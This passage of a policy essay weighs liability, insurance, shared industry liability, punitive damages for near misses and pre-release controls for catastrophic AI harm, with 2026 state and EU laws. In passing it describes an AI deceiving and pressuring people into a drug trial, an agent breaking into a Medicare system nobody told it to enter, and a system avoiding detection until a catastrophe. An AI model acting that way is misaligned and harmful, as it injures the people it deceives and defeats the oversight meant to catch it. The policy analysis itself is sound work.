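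Specialist policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is 0.15% of the $200 billion catastrophe in Ramakrishnan's example. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which involved no physical damage.

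Leung and colleagues think the one new problem for insurers is that many of their customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year and will pay more than $200 million less than once in 500 years. But if all the claims depend on a single model that fails once in 100 years, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion in reserve.

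With so little cover available, requiring developers to insure against $200 billion of harm would amount to a ban, while requiring $300 million of cover would leave almost all of a catastrophe uninsured. Weil accepts something close to a ban for the riskiest models. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he suggested that a regulator should estimate the worst harm a model could do and let its developer release it only with that much cover. The developer would then have to convince a cautious insurer, as well as itself, that the model was safe enough to release. Weil thought the largest policies available were about $10 billion and wanted to test how far insurers would go beyond that.

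Compulsory insurance also leaves out harm for which the insured isn't legally liable, as the uninfected farms near Pirbright show. If victims can trace only 5% of the attacks made with a publicly downloadable model back to it, an insurer will charge the model's publisher for about 5% of the harm.

### The nuclear model

Private insurers would not cover nuclear power plants at a price their operators could pay, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. Since 2024 the operator of a large reactor has had to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, this provides about $16 billion in total. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether taxpayers should pay the rest. The Act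 now runs until 2065.

The operator's cover pays for whichever company is legally responsible, including the reactor's builder, so victims have much less need to work out whom to sue. After a serious release of radiation, operators also give up most of their usual legal defences. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families within days, and they eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs. No accident has yet been large enough to require payments from the other operators.

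Trout (2024) proposes a version for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. Only these developers could be sued for such events, their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure it.

The best evidence for this plan is how closely nuclear insurers watch their customers. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on this kind of liability cover, sends its own engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. A mutual that insures the utilities' own losses requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects plants. According to Trout, the institute once got a utility's two top executives removed by telling the utility's board and the federal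 regulator about warnings the executives had ignored.

Critics object that the cap is a subsidy, because operators don't pay for the part of a disaster above $16 billion. Japan expects to pay more than ¥9 trillion, roughly $60 billion, in compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident. Estimates of the subsidy depend heavily on how likely such accidents are assumed to be. In 1990, the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor, and Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later corrected their figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008.

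Trout replies that every company's liability is already capped at what it owns. A legal cap well above that, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, gives the company or its insurer more to lose. Without a cap, premiums would be prohibitive. He also doubts that raising a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them do less.

The first part of this reply is convincing for a developer that could not pay $200 billion. But doing less may be what society needs. In the earlier example of two ways to release a model, one carried a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage and the other a 1% chance of $5 trillion. Under a $200 billion cap, the expected liability is $2 billion for each, so liability still gives the developer no reason to avoid the worse one. Also, if victims can sue only the developer, a careless deployer faces no threat of liability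 to them.

The comparison with reactors is also limited because American reactors are few, their locations are known, and one regulator oversees them. CSIS points out that companies have built the same AI models into millions of business processes, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of firms with no common regulator. The Act clearly applies after a reactor accident, but officials might argue for years over whether thousands of separate losses made up one AI catastrophe.

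### Shared residual liability

The nuclear scheme charges each operator for the others' accidents, but only up to a fixed sum per reactor. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a similar charge for AI developers without that limit. If a leading developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would together pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from the American state funds that make insurers cover the policies of a failed competitor. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue.

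Suppose five developers have $100 billion each, and one has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of harm. If the harm happens, that developer pays $100 billion and the other four pay $50 billion each. Victims receive everything they lost, instead of the third they would receive today.

The developer at fault loses $100 billion with or without the scheme, so any extra incentive for care has to come from the other four. Suppose a $1.2 billion safeguard would halve the risk. It would save the risky developer $500 million in expected liability and each rival $250 million, for a total of $1.5 billion. The risky developer would find it worth buying if the rivals contributed at least $700 million, but each rival would rather let the others pay.

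Friedman thinks the companies would overcome this by agreeing on safety standards, outside audits and shared research. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done despite competing with each other. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist propose such a mutual for AI companies, which would enforce standards and have members review one another's incidents. They complain that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, when the suits could have led to expert investigations.

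The nuclear industry shows that companies that share the cost of accidents can police each other, though the shared cost was probably not the main reason they did. Most American utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could open their control rooms to one another without losing customers. They also feared that another accident would lead the regulator or the public to close every plant. AI developers, by contrast, guard their methods from rivals who would profit from them, and a developer that learned of a competitor's dangerous flaw might be more inclined to advertise it than to help fix it. Advertising the flaw would also be a form of policing, but it would discourage companies from letting competitors inspect their systems.

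The companies could also collude. Friedman would give them an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove doubt about whether safety agreements are legal. Companies that may lawfully agree to delay a dangerous model can more easily agree to delay a safe one, or to set standards that smaller rivals can't afford to meet. A narrower exemption covering only agreements filed with a regulator would reduce this risk.

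Shared liability would also give companies a common interest in defeating victims' claims, because all of them would pay when one lost in court. They might help defend each other's cases, lobby together for weaker liability or keep quiet about a common defect, much as the asbestos executives did in the 1930s. Friedman acknowledges that the scheme depends on courts holding developers liable.

He also answers the objection that companies will take more risks if their rivals share the cost. Rivals would pay nothing until the developer at fault had exhausted its own money, so that developer would have as much to lose as before. However, he thinks this rule might be unwise if it bankrupted a developer close to a safety breakthrough, so he considers starting the rivals' payments earlier and treating them as a loan. An earlier start would weaken the incentive for the developer at fault, and a bankrupt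 company can't repay a loan.

Each developer's share of the liability could be based on computing power or revenue, which are easy to measure but indicate size more than care. A large developer that doubled its spending on safety would still owe the same amount when a rival failed. The formula could reward safety only if the authorities could also measure it.

### Punitive damages for near misses

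Insurance and shared liability increase the money available after a harm, but neither helps if the harm leaves nobody able to sue. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages after a near miss, meaning a limited harm that the defendant can pay for and that shows a much larger one was possible. These damages would equal the expected cost of the larger harm.

Suppose an incident costs its victims $10 million and shows that the release carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $1 trillion harm. The added charge is $1 trillion divided by 10,000, or $100 million, so the developer pays $110 million in all. If only one in five such releases led to a successful lawsuit, the charge would have to be $500 million to have the same effect. Shavell multiplies damages for the same reason when injurers often escape liability.

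On the AXRP podcast, Weil gave the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers honestly. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, and a few hundred fall ill. They could sue for their injuries. The system's willingness to deceive people for its goal also suggests that it, or one like it, might have done something far worse. Courts would add the most to the damages when the precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

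Critics can object that no jury knows the chance of a disaster that has never happened. The charge moves in step with the estimate:

| Jury's estimate of the chance of a $1 trillion harm | Added charge | Added charge compared with the $10 million compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 100 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 10 times |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 million | One tenth |

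Weil replies that juries already set amounts for pain and suffering after hearing experts on both sides. Juries need not be accurate in each case, because developers respond to the average charge they expect, and overestimates and underestimates cancel out. He adds that regulators need to know even more than juries, since they have to decide both how large the risk is and what developers should do about it.

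The averaging argument works if juries' errors have no consistent direction. Anyone can compare awards for car accidents with the actual record, but nobody could find out that juries were always ten times too low for a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil's comparison with regulators is fair for detailed technical rules but weaker for simple ones. A rule that an agent under test must have no internet connection requires no estimate of the chance of disaster. The economist Robin Hanson instead proposed a fixed formula in which damages rise with the number of warning signs on a list that an incident matches. That would limit juries' discretion, though Weil thinks the list is arbitrary and that courts would still have to argue over whether a system met each item.

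American law is a further obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something close to them, so a developer that was merely careless would not owe them. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The $100 million charge in the example is ten times the compensation.

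An earlier case, *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), is more helpful to Weil. The court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But that potential loss was the claimant's own, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Nearly everyone hurt by an AI catastrophe would be outside the case.

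Weil doesn't expect judges to make these changes themselves. State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he thinks a statute that warned developers in advance might satisfy the Supreme Court's concern about fair notice. Such a statute would do less about the limit on the size of awards.

Developers might also remove the warning signs without reducing the danger. A company could train its model not to deceive people in drug trials without making it less likely to deceive them when more is at stake. Weil told AXRP that he worries about this. He would make the damages depend on how closely the smaller harm is connected with the larger risk, so that a superficial fix gains the developer little. But a court can apply that test only to incidents that reach it, and a developer that has trained away the small incidents will face no suit.

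A more direct way to avoid the charge would be to hide the incident. A developer that expected a $110 million judgment could save $70 million by offering the victims $40 million for a confidential settlement, and victims who might lose at trial or wait years for payment could well accept. The developer would still pay four times the harm, so some deterrence would remain, but other developers and the public would learn nothing about the risk. The charge also conflicts with the Australian plan to protect companies that report near misses. OpenAI might have been slower still to report the Medicare breach if the report could have led to a charge for all the harm the breach could have caused.

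Some catastrophes may come without a near miss. A system capable of causing a catastrophe might also be able to avoid detection until it does. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that his proposal would not work for such risks, because the developer would not expect to pay damages beforehand and could not pay them afterwards. He points out that the proposal can work even if no near miss happens, since developers who think one is likely may prevent it to avoid the damages. But a developer confident that its system will either behave well or fail catastrophically would not expect to pay damages for a near miss.

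Like ordinary damages, the charge is also limited by what the developer can pay. If an incident showed a 10% chance of a $1 trillion harm, the developer would owe $100 billion, which few developers could pay. The threat would be weakest for small developers taking the largest risks, so Weil would combine the charge with compulsory insurance.

### The state as insurer of last resort

Governments often end up paying when the party at fault can't, as Japan did for Aum's victims. Several proposals would arrange this in advance. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) suggests compulsory private insurance for developers of the most advanced models, an industry pool for recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal cover for rare losses too large for either. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a similar federal backstop but introduce it in stages.

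The United States has had a federal backstop for terrorism insurance since 2002, after insurers began excluding terrorism from policies following the September 2001 attacks. Each insurer first pays losses of up to 20% of its yearly premiums in the lines of insurance covered. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to an industry total of $100 billion a year, and can recover some of this later through a surcharge on policies. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how the Treasury also publishes a hypothetical attack scenario each year and asks insurers to estimate what it would cost them. The same exercise for AI would give officials and insurers loss estimates before any disaster.

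The government's promise means victims get paid, but developers and insurers may take less care if they expect a rescue. Suppose the state covers losses beyond the first $100 billion and a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. Taxpayers would bear an expected cost of $900 million a year. The state could restore the incentive to take care by charging the developer that sum and halving the fee if the developer halved the risk. Officials would have to estimate the same probabilities as Weil's juries, but they would do so before any harm occurred and could revise the fee every year.

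Investors could carry part of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would want evidence about a developer's safety before buying, and a worrying report could immediately raise the developer's costs. But the world market for such bonds is worth only tens of billions of dollars, and investors don't have a century of records to rely on, as they do with hurricanes.

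### Companies within reach and users out of it

These proposals can affect an anonymous user only through a company, because someone who uses a false name buys no insurance, belongs to no industry pool and will never pay punitive damages. An insurer covering a hosted model could lower the premium if the provider checked customers' identities, kept records for longer or closed suspicious accounts sooner. These measures would make it harder for the Russian operators who used ChatGPT for their progress reports to keep doing so, but they could switch to a downloaded model.

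An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that published its weights, or charge so much that hosting the model would be cheaper. This would matter only if victims could trace the harm and courts could reach the publisher. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments against developers. He also expects liability to have little influence on governments, which are often immune from suit and whose officials respond more to politics than to money.

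Such a treaty could help an American hospital collect from Moonshot only if China agreed to it. It would not help against the pseudonymous volunteers who remove models' safeguards.

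## Controls before the harm and how they combine with punishment

Treaties and insurance policies don't constrain a volunteer who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, but a rule that applies before publication can at least constrain the company that releases the weights. However, the officials who write the rule know less about the model than the company does. In the 1980s, Shavell analyzed how far safety rules and the threat of lawsuits can make up for each other's weaknesses.

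### Why a minimum standard and liability work better together

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modeled parties who each know how much harm they could do and a regulator who knows only the average. The regulator has to require the same care from everyone. If nobody can sue, the best it can do is require the care that suits a party of average danger, which is too much for the safest parties and too little for the most dangerous.

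Under liability, a party that could do more harm takes more care, but still too little if it might escape a suit or be unable to pay in full. When the law also sets a minimum level of care, each party takes either that minimum or the level its expected liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher.

In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the party, and about $7 of extra care halves the chance of one. The right amount to spend on care runs from $69 for the safest party to $92 for the most dangerous. A regulator acting alone should require $86.12. The best minimum changes once victims can also sue:

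| Each party's assets | Chance of a suit after harm | Best legal minimum | Parties that spend only the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could do less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

A party that could do $100,000 of harm spends about $89 on care if it has $80,000 to lose and faces a 90% chance of a suit. That is more than a regulator acting alone would require, so the regulator can lower the minimum to $70 and spare the safest parties some needless expense. If parties have $60,000 to lose and face a 50% chance of a suit, no one spends more than about $80 for fear of being sued, so liability adds nothing to the regulator's minimum.

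The minimum should also rise if the regulator knows of a danger that the parties underestimate. Suppose, in a variation on the $80,000 case, that officials know every accident would do $10,000 more harm than the parties expect. The best minimum then rises from $70 to $81. A government that has secretly tested AI models' hacking abilities may be in a similar position.

A leading AI developer is like the $80,000 party for some harms and the $60,000 party for others. It can pay for a death or a data breach, so liability gives it a reason to do more than the rules require. For a trillion-dollar catastrophe, its assets are too small for liability to have much effect, but a rule against the most dangerous releases would apply regardless of what it could pay.

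Combining prior controls with liability works only if a company that obeys the rules can still be sued. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) instead proposed protecting developers from tort claims over their customers' misuse if they choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but no legal reason to do more than it requires.

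### What each early control can do

**Testing and licensing.** Liability can fail when a developer could not pay for a disaster or would rather not know about a danger. Compulsory testing before release addresses both problems. Licensing goes further by preventing release until an official approves the model. Both are limited by the quality of the tests, which can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for.

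Ramakrishnan adds another reason to act early. The threat of liability could make a developer more reckless after it has already caused an enormous harm. If the developer expects the eventual judgment to bankrupt it, it has little to lose from a second harm, and might race ahead with a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

Restricting a model to vetted organisations keeps it from attackers whom no penalty would deter. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction gives defenders time to repair their systems, but only the few months before open-weight models catch up.

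**Identity checks** raise the chance that police can trace misuse to a person. They should work best on amateurs such as the booter customers, because a professional can buy a stolen identity or work from a country that won't extradite.

**Provider monitoring** can interrupt a crime in preparation, as it did in Florida, so it is useful even against someone who expects to die. It depends on requests looking suspicious, so a provider can easily miss a plan that a user splits into innocent-looking questions. Providers also can't see what users do with a model they have downloaded.

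**Endangerment offences** punish people for creating a risk, whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, a driver over the alcohol limit commits an offence even if he gets home safely. Suppose a drunken trip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone, and the driver would pay $1 million to avoid the prison term that would follow. The expected penalty is $10 a trip. A 1 in 500 chance of a roadside test, with a fine and driving ban he would pay $10,000 to avoid, has an expected penalty of $20 a trip. The police also don't have to wait for a death or prove what caused it.

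Tests deter people only if they face a real chance of being tested. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by about two-thirds when Britain introduced breath tests in 1967. The effect faded over the next few years, probably because drivers learned how rarely the police tested anyone.

Some laws that apply to AI misuse already punish dangerous conduct before it causes harm. Japan convicted Hayashi of creating a virus without having to show that he had attacked anyone. In the United States, keeping certain pathogens without registering is a crime even if they are never released. A similar offence for AI agents could be running one with an open internet connection and no safeguards. A prosecutor in the Medicare case would then not have had to prove that OpenAI intended a break-in. The offence needs a threshold that is as easy to check as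 a blood-alcohol limit. No such threshold exists for a "dangerous" model, but an inspector can establish whether a computer was connected to the internet.

### The law in December 2026

No statute in the United States requires a licence to release an AI model, but three states require the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, such as one involving a weapon of mass destruction or an AI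 system that escapes control. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and protect employees who report dangers.

SB 53 works partly as an endangerment law, because a developer that breaks its own published plan can owe a penalty before anyone gets hurt. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the main duties cover. A California Legislature analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. They also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. On the published facts, OpenAI would not have had to report the Medicare breach under SB 53, since nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive the company.

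New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, describes it as close to the Californian law but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of 15 days. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, mainly requires them to disclose the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and does not require any information about whether the model is safe. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the original bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million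 and $3 million.

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is the first to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits partly address Ramakrishnan's worry about companies that prefer not to know, but they check compliance with the law and start only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

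The state laws are also politically vulnerable. In a December 2025 order, the president told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties than California's law. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market. A company with $50 billion in turnover could be fined up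 to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Act also requires checks before sale for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices, but the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Europe has also changed what happens after harm by revising its Product Liability Directive, which now treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The revised rules cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Makers are strictly liable for defects that cause death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. If a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its link to the injury once the claimant shows that it is likely. This would have helped many mass-tort claimants. But the directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a shop that lost a day's trade would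 still get nothing under it. It also excludes free open-source software supplied outside any business. Tran notes that the EU never adopted a separate AI liability directive, which would have addressed some of the remaining problems of proof.

The American federal government relies on a formally voluntary framework. President Trump's order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers of models above a threshold can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected "trusted partners". NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

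Within weeks, the administration had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the system a de facto involuntary licensing regime, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the other side of politics, agrees. Officials finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell which models it covers. In October the White House and several companies added a voluntary statement of responsibilities, which Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) describes as a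 path towards self-regulation.

| Law or framework | What it requires before harm | What it does after harm |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety plan, risk summaries, protection for whistleblowers | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Published safety plan, risk summaries, filing before operation | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
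| Illinois law (from January 2027) | Transparency duties, yearly outside audit from 2028 | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act | Testing and risk reduction for the largest models, later checks on high-risk systems | Serious-incident reports, orders to withdraw a model |
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing directly | Strict liability for defective software |
| US voluntary framework | Up to 30 days of government access, early release to trusted partners | Nothing |

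None of the three state laws creates a new right for victims to sue. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave existing claims intact, so they can work alongside negligence law in the way Shavell recommended. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability*, a 2025 paper, argues that even voluntary standards already carry legal force in this way, because American courts ask what practice was reasonable and not merely what was common. A published plan therefore gives a claimant something definite to compare with the company's conduct. But the company also has a reason to keep its plan vague, since it can be fined or lose a lawsuit over any promise it breaks.

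### Which should lead

The argument over whether tort law or regulation should take priority began in the legal publication Lawfare in May 2024. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) gave tort an important but "subsidiary" role, in which it could fill the gap until regulation arrived and support it afterwards. Courts can judge new practices case by case without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and an industry would find it harder to capture courts in 50 states than a single regulator. But judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think it unfair, and most claims settle before a court can clarify the law. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation if they had to choose one.

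Weil replied that August that tort law should be central. He argued that a regulator has to write rules before a model fails, while a jury can learn about the danger from how it failed. In his view, companies that expect to pay for harm would take the obviously worthwhile precautions anyway, so regulation would matter mainly for the doubtful ones, where officials are most likely to be wrong. An agency also cannot require a safety method that nobody has invented, which is why Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power, where engineers know how to make a plant safe.

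The two sides overlap. Weil wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance, and the compulsory insurance he proposes would work like a licence issued by an insurer instead of an official. He also accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for open-weight releases and for protecting models from foreign governments' hackers.

Researchers still dispute whether small failures will come before large ones, which matters because Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on developers expecting near misses. His claim that companies would take sensible precautions anyway holds only for harms that they can pay for and that victims can trace. He has the better argument for those harms, which include most of the cases now in court, but a minimum standard has to be the main control for catastrophes.

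Ramakrishnan has moved in that direction himself. In a September 2024 newspaper article, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. In his 2026 article, he says they are now emerging, so the independent checks he calls for should be compulsory. He also suggests using liability to support such checks, for example by making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had never hired competent outside investigators.

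### The case against early control

The most common objection to controls before the harm is that officials don't know enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that acting too early can entrench bad policy, while waiting can leave people unprotected. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, since companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is sensible while the likely harms are reversible, but a company's plan and report cannot stop a release, even when both show it to be dangerous.

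Early control also delays benefits. The model in the earlier example brought $10 million of benefits a year but had a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing a $120 million loss in the second year. Waiting 30 days for testing costs about $0.8 million. Stopping a dangerous model saves $110 million, the loss minus the first year's benefits, so a test that always caught the danger would be worth $11 million on average. The wait is worthwhile if the test catches at least 8% of dangerous models. The same wait would not be worthwhile for most ordinary software, where harm is much less likely and much smaller.

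RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restrictions on American models may also hand Chinese companies a victory in foreign markets. If customers moved to Chinese open-weight models, fewer people would use services that can be monitored. OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default.

Officials can abuse power over releases. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) criticises the June order as government by "broad executive discretion" that bypasses ordinary rules. A secret framework makes this worse, because a company that loses access to its customers can't show that officials treated a rival more gently. Published criteria and a right to appeal in court would address much of this objection, but publication would also reveal to developers, and perhaps attackers, what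 the tests measure. Identity checks and monitoring also burden people who have done nothing wrong, particularly where governments can demand the records.

The hardest objection to answer is that early controls have limited reach. A state can fine a company with offices and customers on its territory, but California's revenue threshold leaves out smaller developers, and the legislature acknowledged that their models may become dangerous too. A national licence also doesn't stop people from downloading model weights published abroad. Early control of American models can therefore delay the danger by some months, after which defence has to rely on other measures, such as software repairs and screening by companies that make DNA to order.

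### Matching the tool to the harm

| Type of harm | Tool to rely on first | Why its conditions hold |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to its user's death | Negligence and product liability suits | The company can pay, the conversations survive, relatives can sue, and later users benefit from the first cases |
| A small company gives thousands of people faulty AI advice | Compulsory insurance or a bond | The company could not pay a judgment, but it can pay a premium or close |
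| An amateur uses a hosted model for fraud or an attack | Warnings, identity checks and ordinary prosecution | Newcomers often leave traces, live within reach of the police and respond to a visible risk |
| A professional gang abroad defrauds people | Account closures and payment freezes | They do not require an arrest, and the money is sometimes recoverable |
| A cloned voice or fake image comes from an unknown tool | Rules requiring traceable output and quick removal | The victim cannot name the toolmaker, but regulators can reach the main services |
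| An agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter | Safety rules for running agents, with fines for breaking them | Intent is hard to prove, while an inspector can check internet access and monitoring |
| Attackers use an open-weight model | Testing before publication, then faster software repairs | Nobody can log its use or recall it afterwards |
| Someone seeks help with a biological attack | Vetted access, monitoring and DNA screening | The attacker may not fear punishment, but still needs a model and materials |
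| A release could cause more harm than its developer can pay for | Compulsory testing with power to stop the release, backed by damages for near misses | The rule works whatever the developer owns, and the damages add a reason for care while a court can still collect them |
| Fakes slowly erode public trust | Labelling rules, with weak evidence that they work | Nobody has a claim to bring, so liability has nothing to act on |
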